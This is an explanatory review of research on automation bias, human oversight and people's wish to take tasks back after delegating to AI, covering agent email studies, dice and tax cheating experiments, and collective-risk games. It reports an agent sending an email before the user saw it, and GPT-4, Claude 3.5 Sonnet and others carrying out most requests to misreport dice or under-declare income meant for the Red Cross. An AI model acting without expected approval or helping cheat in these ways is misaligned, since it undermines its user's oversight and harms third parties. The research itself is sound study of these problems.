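# Automation bias and the preference for doing a task oneself after using AI

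## Delegation, control and automation bias

Delegation means handing a task to another person or an AI system to do on one's behalf. The person who delegates is the principal. An AI agent gives the principal answers, as a chatbot does, but also takes actions, such as sending a message or making a payment.

Many people who have delegated a task to AI want to take it back, yet people who work with automation often fail to check it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% when a suggestion they believed came from an AI was wrong. Psychologists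 call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when contrary evidence is available.

The same person can show automation bias and also prefer to do a task themselves after using AI. How these two results fit together depends on which decision the experimenters studied and what they measured.

### Three decisions in one email

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read files, run commands and send messages. In one of five tasks, the agent had to use meeting notes and project files to draft an email asking a professor for clarification, then send it.

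One is assignment, or who does the task. A student might weigh the minutes saved by delegating against the wish to choose their own words when writing to someone who will grade them. The students in this experiment couldn't make that choice because the experimenters had told them to use the agent.

Another is authorisation, or whether the agent may act. A user who lets software write an email has not necessarily allowed it to send one. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students remarked on that. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust fell to 3.10 for the email, compared with 3.80 or more for the other tasks. Pochampally and colleagues called this reaction "delegation regret", meaning discomfort that an agent acted without authorisation even though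 its output was good.

The label is a little imprecise, because the task was to draft *and send* the email, so the agent was literally authorised to send it. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought something should have held it back until a person had read it. The students seem to have wanted final approval of that particular text. The email task also got the lowest success rating of the five, 3.70, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality.

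The remaining decision is acceptance, or whether the result is good enough to use. For the email, this means checking the draft against the notes to see whether it asks the right question and whether it mentions anything the professor shouldn't see. If an agent sends the email before the user checks it, the user can no longer change it.

A preview with a "send" button would have helped here by adding friction, a deliberate step that slows an action so that a person can consider it. But clicking "send" combines authorising the email with accepting its contents, and the click is evidence only of authorisation. A student who approves without reading has kept control of the email but has not checked it. Human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop an AI system, requires the student to read the email as well as approve it.

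### From advice to autonomous action

Engineers have long graded how much a machine does without a person. The best-known scale, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, is the ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In the email example, the computer would offer several drafts at a low level and recommend one of them at a slightly higher level. In the middle of the scale, it sends the email if the student approves. One level up, it sends the email unless the student stops it within a set time. Higher still, it sends the email and then tells the student. Moving up the single level from approval to veto means that the email goes out even if the student isn't paying attention.

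A single number for a whole system's level of automation hides differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far to automate each. An agent might then be free to search the notes but have no autonomy to send anything. Pochampally's students made roughly this distinction. They were content to let the agent find files and compare internship offers, but wanted it to stop before anything reached another person.

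A newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), sorts agents by the role that remains for the user.

| User's role | Division of work | The email |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | The student asks for each sentence and each edit |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together | Both work on the draft, and the student can take over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise or preferences | The agent asks how formal to be, then carries on |
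| Approver | The agent involves the user only for risky or consequential steps | The agent writes alone and asks before sending |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch or switch it off | The student finds the sent email in a log |

The same paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver's role. The problem is relevant because most AI agents are not fully autonomous, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes, and their users still have something to approve or correct.

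### What automation leaves to people

The worry that people supervise machines poorly is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

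Monitoring is hard because people's attention fades. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. She added that making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

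Taking over from an automated system is hard because skill fades with disuse, and because a person who has not been running the process does not know its current state. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

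Bainbridge's deepest objection is that operators have no sound basis for judging a computer's decisions if the computer was installed because it decides better than they do. They can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, which is why she called their job an "impossible task".

The half-hour limit has little bearing on the email, because reading one draft is very different from staring at a still dial for an hour. But the difficulty about knowledge remains. To check the email properly, the student has to read the meeting notes, which was a large part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

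Bainbridge also recorded an early case of people taking a task back from automation. At one plant she knew of, the night crew turned off the automation and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed on site. She connected this with skill and status, and with the misery of a job that is both boring and responsible. This is a single anecdote, but it is evidence of what operators did rather than what they said they preferred.

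### Omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong output without checking it or despite contradictory information. Suppose the agent marks doubtful passages in its drafts. The student makes an omission error if they miss an out-of-date deadline because the agent left it unmarked. They make a commission error if they accept the agent's recommendation of the wrong recipient even though the course page open in the next window shows the right one.

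Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, quoted in the hiring paper *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers both. It describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the bias similarly and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

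In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty undergraduates completed simulated flights on a personal computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

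Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overconfidence in the aid is a poor explanation for their failure to look at the gauges, because they estimated its reliability at about 82% when it was actually 94%.

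Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They responded correctly to about eleven more of the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer of the twelve where it was wrong or silent. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people did not become more careful as it got worse. The comparison also counts all events equally, although some would matter more to a pilot than others.

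In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, decision-support software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was incorrect.

A wrong final answer does not by itself prove automation bias, since the person might have got it wrong unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes one remedy from an earlier review, which is to record a person's judgement before and after they see the system's output and count how often they abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong output. This method clearly identifies commission errors, but experimenters need a comparison group with no aid, as Skitka had, to measure omissions.

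### Complacency, aversion and justified reliance

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and researchers disagree about where to separate them. Complacency usually means monitoring a system too little while assuming that it works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by type of failure. Wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice reveals complacency, so they class omission errors as complacency. Here, automation bias covers both omission errors and errors from following wrong advice, and complacency is one cause of them.

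Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the human alternative. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places the two at either end of a spectrum, with people ignoring correct predictions at one end and deferring to wrong ones at the other. Wanting to take a task back is not enough to show aversion. A student who won't let an AI agent send an email unseen isn't objecting to algorithms in particular if they would refuse a human assistant too, and a student who writes better emails than the agent has good reason to keep the task.

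Between the two faults lies justified reliance, where trust matches how reliable the aid really is, a standard that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws from human-factors research. Nobody can check everything, so the standard cannot be that people always check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the mistake, *L* the cost of letting it through and *c* the cost of checking. Say one email in fifty contains an embarrassing mistake, the student would spot half of these, and each one that gets through costs thirty minutes of apology. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 30 minutes, or 18 seconds. A quick read is justified and a five-minute audit isn't. If the mistake would cost ten hours, the check is worth six minutes. Skitka's students could find the truth on a gauge in front of them, so *c* was small,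 though the joystick task was competing for their eyes.

Trust is also distinct from reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as usually unintended and observable in measurable failures of judgement. A person can say they distrust a system and still rely on it too much, and Skitka's students did something close to this.

### Saying, choosing and checking

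Experiments in this field measure three different things: whether people say they prefer to do a task themselves, whether they delegate it, and whether they notice the AI's mistakes. A student could easily score differently on each. For example, they might say they prefer to write their own emails, but hand the next one to an agent late at night and not notice that it contains the wrong date.

A stated preference is what people say they would choose. It is easy to collect and can cover situations that do not exist yet. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, so the answers may reflect how people like to see themselves or a temporary annoyance.

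Choices that affect earnings can be used to measure how much people value doing a task themselves. The control premium is the expected earnings a person gives up in order to decide or act personally. Suppose an agent would earn someone $10 on average, and the person would earn $9 by doing the task alone. If the person knows both figures and still does the task alone, the control premium is $1. A person who wrongly expects to earn $11 alone would make the same choice out of overconfidence, even without any preference for control.

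In an earlier study by Köbis and colleagues, about half of participants chose to delegate reporting results to a machine rather than do it themselves. Comparing this with the 74% does not show that people act against their stated preferences. The two figures come from different studies with different ways of instructing the machine, and the 74% answered only after trying both the task and delegation.

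Checking accuracy is how well people tell good output from bad. To measure it, experimenters have to include both planted errors and correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every mistake but get no use from the system. Neither of the other measurements can replace it. Pochampally's students rated being asked first at 4.65, but that is a stated preference about authorisation. The email contained no planted mistake, so we don't know how many of the 20 would have caught one in the preview they wanted.

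## The dice and tax experiments: what people preferred after delegating

The 74% figure comes from a research project on whether people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them. Köbis and colleagues asked about future preferences only in closing questionnaires. The project included 13 experiments and more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The researchers designed their comparisons to measure cheating, not to explain the preference, so the meaning of the 74% depends heavily on what participants had done by the time they answered.

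### Reporting dice for money

In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. Each report paid that number of US cents, from one to six, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned a bonus of 35 cents. Someone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

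The sums are tiny, but behaviour in the task predicts real dishonesty such as fare-dodging, and researchers have used it in hundreds of studies. The rolls appeared on a screen, so the experimenters could see exactly who had lied. People tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a die in private, which may partly explain why about 95% of those who reported their own rolls told the truth.

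### Three ways to instruct a machine

In study 1, the experimenters randomly assigned 597 US adults either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program. Those who delegated used one of three interfaces to instruct the program.

With the rule-based interface, participants entered what the program should report for each face of the die. To cheat, they had to enter a false report explicitly, such as a 6 for a roll of 2. With the supervised-learning interface, they chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, a set of all sixes, or a set that inflated some of the rolls. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, which left some doubt about what the program would do.

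The goal-based interface was a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Each position had a target total between 35 and 60, and the program kept changing reports at random until they added up to the target. Participants saw only the labels at the two ends.

Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, except that those offered a machine could now choose whether to delegate or report for themselves. The study's honesty rates for the machine cover only the people who delegated.

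| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants, both studies | 95% confidence interval, study 1 | Chose to delegate, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90–98% | no machine on offer |
| Program following rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 104 of 195 (53%) |
| Program trained on examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 103 of 201 (51%) |
| Program pursuing a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 99 of 200 (50%) |

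Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability, since a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie. They had not expected honesty to fall with the rule-based interface, which doesn't offer that deniability.

The 15% figure may partly reflect carelessness, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Someone who set it at random had a six in seven chance of choosing a setting that counted as cheating. But carelessness can't fully explain the result. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, while random settings would have put only a sixth of them there. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into categories.

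The labels on the dial matter too, because "maximize profit" doesn't sound much like an instruction to lie. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave a similar dial to 788 people and relabelled its ends "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for some of them. With the new labels, 30% chose the fully honest setting, compared with 11% with the old ones, and 20% chose the most dishonest setting, compared with 31%. The other 70% of people who saw the new labels still asked for some over-reporting. A preview of what the program would report at each setting made no significant difference, even though people who had it tried out more settings.

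These are the project's most striking numbers, but the people behind the 74% used none of these interfaces.

### Instructions in plain language

For study 3, Köbis and colleagues recruited 390 people and had each do the dice task three ways, in random order. Participants reported ten rolls themselves, wrote an instruction for a chatbot to report for them, and wrote another for a human agent. An instruction could be as short as eight characters. The experimenters picked one version at random to decide the bonus, so participants had reason to take all three seriously.

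In 2023 and 2024, many participants might not have known whether a chatbot could follow an instruction like this, so the experimenters showed them a short video of the machine carrying out honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions. They showed matching videos for the other two versions.

Afterwards, participants reread their instructions and stated what they had meant each agent to report for ten rolls. By their own account, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with the rule-based interface. Independent raters who read the instructions put the figure at 40%, so participants may have understated how often they asked for cheating. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

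A separate group of 975 people and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, carried out the same instructions. The people could earn five cents for every roll they reported as the principal had intended. Both the people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the principal wanted maximum cheating, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and the people in only 42%, even though refusing cost them money.

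In later tests with the same kind of request, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The most effective safeguard was an outright ban on misreporting at the end of the principal's instruction, which someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add.

### A tax for the Red Cross

A die roll is an odd thing to delegate, and nobody in particular loses when a participant lies about it. Study 4 used a more familiar situation. Participants earned income by sorting odd and even numbers quickly and accurately over four rounds. They then had to declare what they had earned, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. If a participant earned *Y* and declared *R*, they kept

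*Y* − 0.35*R*

For each dollar earned, participants kept 65 cents if they declared everything, 82.5 cents if they declared half, and the full dollar if they declared nothing. Underreporting reduced the amount that went to the charity, which participants supported at an average of 5.7 out of 7.

As before, each participant declared income personally, instructed a chatbot to declare it and instructed a human agent to declare it. On average, participants intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%. The difference is small but statistically clear, unlike in the dice task. GPT-4 carried out 61% of the requests to declare nothing, and human agents carried out 26%.

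### The closing question

At the end of studies 3 and 4, the experimenters asked participants whether they would prefer to do similar tasks themselves in future, delegate them to a human agent or delegate them to a machine agent. In the tax study, participants ranked the three options. Doing the task themselves was the first preference of 74% of participants in both studies, roughly 289 of 390 in the dice study and 514 of 695 in the tax study.

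The sampling error is easy to work out. For the dice study, the 95% interval is

0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 390) = 0.74 ± 0.044

or roughly 70% to 78%. The tax study's larger sample narrows this to between 71% and 77%. Chance therefore can't account for the majority, and the same figure turned up with two different tasks. The formula assumes a random sample, however, and these were volunteers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers aimed to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, but people who sign up to do small online tasks may be unusually willing to do small online tasks.

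Köbis and colleagues started the tax study with 993 participants, then removed 41 as probable bots and another 257 whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the reporting task. Those 257 had just failed at delegating, so they might have been even keener than the rest to do the task themselves. But even if all of them had preferred to delegate, 54% of participants, counting those 257, would still have chosen to do it themselves.

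The 74% of participants who put themselves first preferred doing the task themselves to using either the human agent or the machine, so this figure alone can't show algorithm aversion. To look for aversion in these studies, one would compare how many people preferred the human agent to the machine with how many preferred the machine, since the 74% is compatible with either agent being more popular.

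The wording is also ambiguous. A "comparable" task might be another dull job for a few cents, or any task in which people can earn more by lying. A participant who read it the second way could have been expressing a view about responsibility, and perhaps a wish to look responsible, in a questionnaire that also asked about guilt. The answer had no consequences for participants, because no future task followed.

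### Honest participants and cheats

Participants who had behaved honestly had the strongest preference for doing the task themselves. Most of those who had cheated, whether partly or fully, also preferred to do it themselves.

An honest participant had little to gain from an agent, because the dice paid 35 cents whoever reported them and an agent might make a mistake. A participant who wanted to cheat had more to gain, at least if people delegate to keep some moral distance from a lie. If that distance mattered a great deal to cheaters, most of them should have wanted an agent. They didn't, which suggests that the preference for doing the task oneself doesn't come only from honest people avoiding temptation.

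But cheats also had a selfish reason to do the job themselves. Reporting ten sixes guaranteed them 60 cents, while most human agents would not have followed an instruction to cheat. Participants didn't know the compliance rates, but they could easily have suspected that a stranger might refuse to lie for them. This explanation works less well for the machine, because they had watched a video of it carrying out a dishonest instruction.

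The comparison between honest people and cheats is also only a correlation. Participants chose whether to cheat, so the honest ones may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful or more interested in the task. Köbis and colleagues collected many measures of guilt and other moral emotions, but found no clear interpretation of them. Rahwan thinks participants have a moral compass that delegation makes easier to ignore. That is one possible reading, but the closing question did not cover people's reasons for their answers.

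### When delegation was optional

Of the project's studies, study 2 comes closest to testing what people choose when the choice has consequences. Of the 596 people offered a machine, 306 (51%) delegated. If people in study 2 had shared the preferences reported in studies 3 and 4, at most about 26% would have delegated.

The gap doesn't show that people like delegating less once they have tried it. The studies differed in interface and timing, people in studies 3 and 4 could also choose a human agent, and only the choice in study 2 had consequences. The closing questions in study 2 don't settle the matter either, because they were about whether participants would rather delegate to a human or a machine and didn't include doing the task oneself as an answer.

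In study 2, about half of participants delegated, whether they had to write out rules, choose examples or set a dial. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the interface gave them more cover for cheating. The cover changed how people behaved once they had delegated, but apparently didn't make them more likely to delegate. Those who chose to delegate cheated at about the same rates as those required to delegate in study 1.

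An even split doesn't quite establish the paper's claim that people were largely undecided about delegating. Half of the participants may have firmly preferred to use the machine and half firmly preferred not to, or nearly everyone may have been close to indifferent. To tell which, the experimenters would have had to make one option pay slightly more and see how many people switched.

The rate of delegation varies with the task, so 51% should not be read as a natural rate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports a set of economic games, played for real consequences, in which participants could let an AI decide for them. With the same AI available, they delegated between 24% and 28% of their decisions in the Stag Hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, and between 51% and 55% when deciding whether to trust another player. Participants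 in the Stag Hunt mostly wanted to cooperate, and the paper suggests they did not want to risk an AI failing to do so. In every game, delegating was more attractive because it spared participants from writing a justification.

### What participants had experienced before they answered

Köbis and colleagues measured the preference once, after participants had finished all three versions of the task. They describe no earlier measurement and no group in studies 3 and 4 that stated a preference without having delegated first. The result therefore can't show that delegating caused the preference.

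The published figure of 74% doesn't show how delegating affected people's preference for doing the task themselves. If 74% would also have preferred this on arrival, delegating changed nothing overall. If 85% would have, delegating made people more willing to use an agent. If 50% would have, it made many people less willing to use one. Putting the tasks in random order doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, because everyone had delegated twice before being asked.

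The experimenters could have settled this with a fairly small change, by randomly assigning some people to only report their own dice and then asking them the same question with the same explanation of the two agents. The difference between the groups would be the effect of delegating. Asking everyone both before and after would also help, although people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

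A more basic limit is that participants had experienced the effort of handing a task over, but had little or no experience of getting the result back. They wrote their instructions and answered the question before any human agent had carried out those instructions, since the human agents did their part in a later experiment. Köbis and colleagues also describe no step at which participants saw what the machine had reported for them. Participants' evidence about the machine's performance was a video of it handling other people's instructions. Someone who uses an AI agent at work, by contrast, usually sees the finished email or spreadsheet and can be pleased or annoyed by it.

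Delegating took real effort in the dice study. Participants who reported personally entered ten numbers. To delegate, the same participants had to write an instruction, and they were later asked to go through ten rolls and state what the agent should have reported for each. They did this for both agents shortly before the question about the future. This extra step gave the researchers a good measure of intended cheating, but it may also have made delegating seem like doing the task twice.

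### Small stakes, dull work and older models

In *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, Rahwan describes the tasks as "somewhat tedious and low-stakes" and treats it as notable that people still preferred to do the work themselves when they could have left it to a machine.

Delegating would not have saved participants much time or effort, though. Suppose reporting one roll takes three seconds and writing a clear instruction takes a minute. Delegation then starts to save time after twenty rolls, and participants had ten. It would have helped even less in the tax study, where participants had to do the tedious part, sorting numbers, themselves in every version. They could delegate only declaring an amount of income, and writing a sentence about that amount is hardly quicker than entering it. Someone with a thousand die rolls to report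 or a real tax return to file might well answer differently.

The low stakes also make the answers harder to interpret. At most 25 cents was at stake in dishonest reporting and nothing in honest reporting, so participants had little financial reason to fear an agent's mistake. Worry about losing money is therefore a rather weak explanation for the preference, and a very mild liking for doing things oneself would be enough to produce it. Because nobody had to give up any earnings to keep the task, the 74% measures how many people leaned towards doing it themselves but not how strongly, and it can't be turned into a control premium. Köbis and colleagues nevertheless suggest from this result that systems should always let people decline to delegate, or even make that the default.

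The models are also old by now. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2024) reported dice results with GPT-4 in October 2024, and the researchers used a November 2023 version of that model as the machine agent. The newest model in the later safeguard tests, Llama 3.3, came out in December 2024.

The age of the models probably matters less to the preference for doing the task oneself than it seems to. GPT-4 followed honest instructions almost perfectly, so a more capable model could hardly have reported dice better for the honest majority. But people have since become more familiar with handing work to AI. Participants who needed a video to learn that a chatbot could follow written instructions had little basis for a settled view about delegating to one. More experience could have made people more willing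 to delegate or given them specific complaints, and we can't tell which from these studies.

A more recent survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), asked people how far they trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a team of the two in each scenario. It draws on earlier work proposing that motivation, difficulty, risk and trust together determine which tasks people will hand over. The survey also asked whether automation would take away some of the value of doing an activity themselves. Most of Köbis's participants preferred to report their die rolls themselves, even though the task is easy, carries almost no risk and is one few people can find fulfilling. Worrying about lost value makes sense for cooking or writing to a friend, but it is hard to see what a person loses when a machine types in a die roll.

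## Games in which the AI did better and people still preferred to act

Participants in the dice and tax studies answered without seeing what an agent had reported for them. In other experiments, people watched an agent play a game on their behalf and saw the result. The experimenters also compared groups with and without agents, so we can ask what people would lose by acting for themselves.

### A shared target and a 90% risk

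*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game that models problems such as climate change, where people pay now to avoid a loss later. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they lose everything.

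If everyone gives 2 units in every round, the account reaches

6 × 2 × 10 = 120

and each player keeps 40 − 20 = 20 units. A player who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference, which they can do by giving 24 each. But if nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep only 0.1 × 40 = 4 units. Everyone therefore wants the group to succeed, and a selfish player wants the others to pay for it.

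In one version, 90 participants each picked an agent to play for them and could not change it once the game had started. The agents were simple rules, not modern AI systems. Three always gave the same amount each round (0, 2 or 4 units). A fourth gave only if the other five players had contributed 10 units or less in the previous round, and a fifth gave only if they had contributed 10 or more. In a second version, 48 participants customised an agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and what it should give when the others' contributions were above, below or exactly at that threshold.

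| Who made the contributions | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six agents that participants had chosen | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six agents that participants had customised | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

There are too few groups to be confident that the agents helped. Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.36 for the difference between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 36% of the time if the agents made no difference. Combining the two kinds of delegation gives 20 successes in 23 groups and lowers *p* only to about 0.20. The all-human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play by hand or delegate.

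Agents could plausibly help, though, because they keep to the rule they started with. Someone playing by hand may start generously, see others give nothing and stop contributing in anger. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes delegation as a form of commitment that limits these emotional reactions. People also seem to have chosen agents with the group in mind. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) reported in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an earlier version of the paper, that most said they wanted to maximise the group's chance of success instead of their own gain.

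If this explanation is right, the group benefits because its members can't change their minds after delegating. A player who likes to be in charge would dislike that restriction.

### Playing again

After the game, the experimenters asked participants whether they would delegate again or play for themselves. Most of those who had chosen an agent, and most who had customised one, said they would rather play for themselves. Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to give up agency and a wish to control one's own contribution in each round.

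Suppose the agents' advantage was real. If players have about 20 units left when the game ends and their group succeeds with probability *s*, each can expect to earn

20 × (*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*))

This comes to 14.0 units at the all-human groups' success rate and 17.6 units at the success rate of the groups with chosen agents. A group that went back to playing by hand would give up about a fifth of its expected earnings.

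But the participants had little way of knowing this. They saw their own group's result, and there is no sign that anyone told them how all-human groups had done. A player whose group had reached the target had no particular reason to think it would have failed without agents.

The calculation is also about the group, but the question was about one person. If the other five players send agents that will keep contributing, the sixth can play by hand and look for a chance to give less. A selfish player could therefore believe that agents are good for the group and still not want to use one.

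Participants may also have preferred to play because playing a game is usually more fun than watching one. After picking an agent, they could only watch it play ten rounds, with up to ten seconds to look at each, so delegating didn't free them to do anything else.

Some people may also have had a low opinion of the agents. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 human players thought that the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. In the mixed groups that succeeded, 16 of 33 thought so, although the agents had contributed about 8% more. Most players couldn't tell which members of their group were agents, so they probably based their answers on what they expected of agents. These people played alongside agents rather than delegating to one, so the participants who delegated may not have felt the same way.

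### Customised agents

Participants who had customised their agent were more often willing to delegate again, though only a minority were. Customised agents succeeded at almost the same rate as chosen ones, so better results can't explain the difference. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that customising an agent makes people trust it more to carry out their goals.

The experiment can't confirm that guess, though it is reasonable. Customising also gave people more to do, and they may have grown attached to something they had made. With 89 answers from one version and 48 from the other, the gap would have to be about 16 percentage points to rule out chance, and probably more because members of a group shared the same result. In the earlier version of the paper, Domingos and colleagues said they would need a different experiment to establish a link between trust and customisation.

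*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models the same game mathematically and predicts the opposite. In the model, higher-earning strategies spread through a population, and the ways of playing differ only in when people make mistakes. Someone playing by hand can slip in any round, someone programming an agent can get any of its settings wrong, and someone choosing a ready-made agent can make only one mistake, which is choosing the wrong agent.

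If the chance of a mistake is 10% each time, a person has a 90% chance of picking the right agent but only a 66% chance of getting four settings right (0.9⁴). The chance of playing all ten rounds by hand without a mistake is only 35%, but each of those mistakes affects one round, while a wrong setting can affect many. In the model, most of the population delegates to ready-made agents when the error rate is below about 38%, but to programmable agents only when it is below about 9%.

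Terrucha and colleagues point out that this contradicts what people said in the 2022 survey. The model considers only earnings, not any satisfaction people get from having designed the agent. People may also underestimate how often they would set one up wrongly. Either would make programmable agents more popular than their earnings justify.

### When people did better by hand

A later experiment shows that agents don't always help in this kind of game. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four with a target of 80 units. Each player again started with 40 units and could meet a fair share of the target by giving 2 units in each of ten rounds.

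The risk of losing everything after a failure was now 50%, so a group that contributes nothing does no worse on average than one that succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 0.5 × 40 = 20 units, the same as a fair contributor keeps when the group succeeds.

Some groups played by hand. In the others, each participant programmed an agent with a first contribution, two strategies for responding to the other players, and an account balance at which to switch from one strategy to the other. Some participants could give 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4.

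With five contribution options, 91% of the groups that played by hand reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated. With three, there was no reliable difference in success. The delegating groups weren't especially selfish, and with three options they contributed more on average than people playing by hand. But their totals landed further from the target, both above and below it. In their second game, the delegating groups with three options collected 79.85 units on average, almost exactly the target, yet many groups still fell short. People playing by hand could adjust during the game, while the agents had to follow their programs to the end.

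Participants learned only after the first game that they would play a second with the same group, so they could not have planned the first around it. Those who had delegated saw how everyone's agent had been set up and could reprogram their own. If their group had failed, they increased their contributions. Groups playing by hand were less likely to succeed in the second game if they had failed in the first, perhaps because their members held a grudge. Only seven of those groups had failed, though, so this is weak evidence about grudges.

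The restart doesn't show whether people wanted to delegate again, because everyone who had delegated in the first game had to do so in the second. Terrucha and colleagues ended the experiment with a questionnaire about preferences, expectations and satisfaction, but the paper's main text doesn't report willingness to delegate again. Any participants who preferred to play by hand with five possible contributions would have been preferring the method that worked better.

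Terrucha and Köbis have since studied what people do after trying both playing for themselves and delegating. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), a research centre's news report, gives first results from four games in which participants played for themselves, had to delegate, or could choose. In all four, they were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing for themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. The report doesn't give the size of the effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for acting oneself. Unlike participants in the 2022 experiment, these participants could compare the two methods.

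### An Advisor, a Coach and a Delegate

The choice so far has been between doing a task and handing it over. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) also offered help that left the decision with the user. In the study, 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what a chip of each colour was worth to them, but not how much the others valued most of the colours. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined it.

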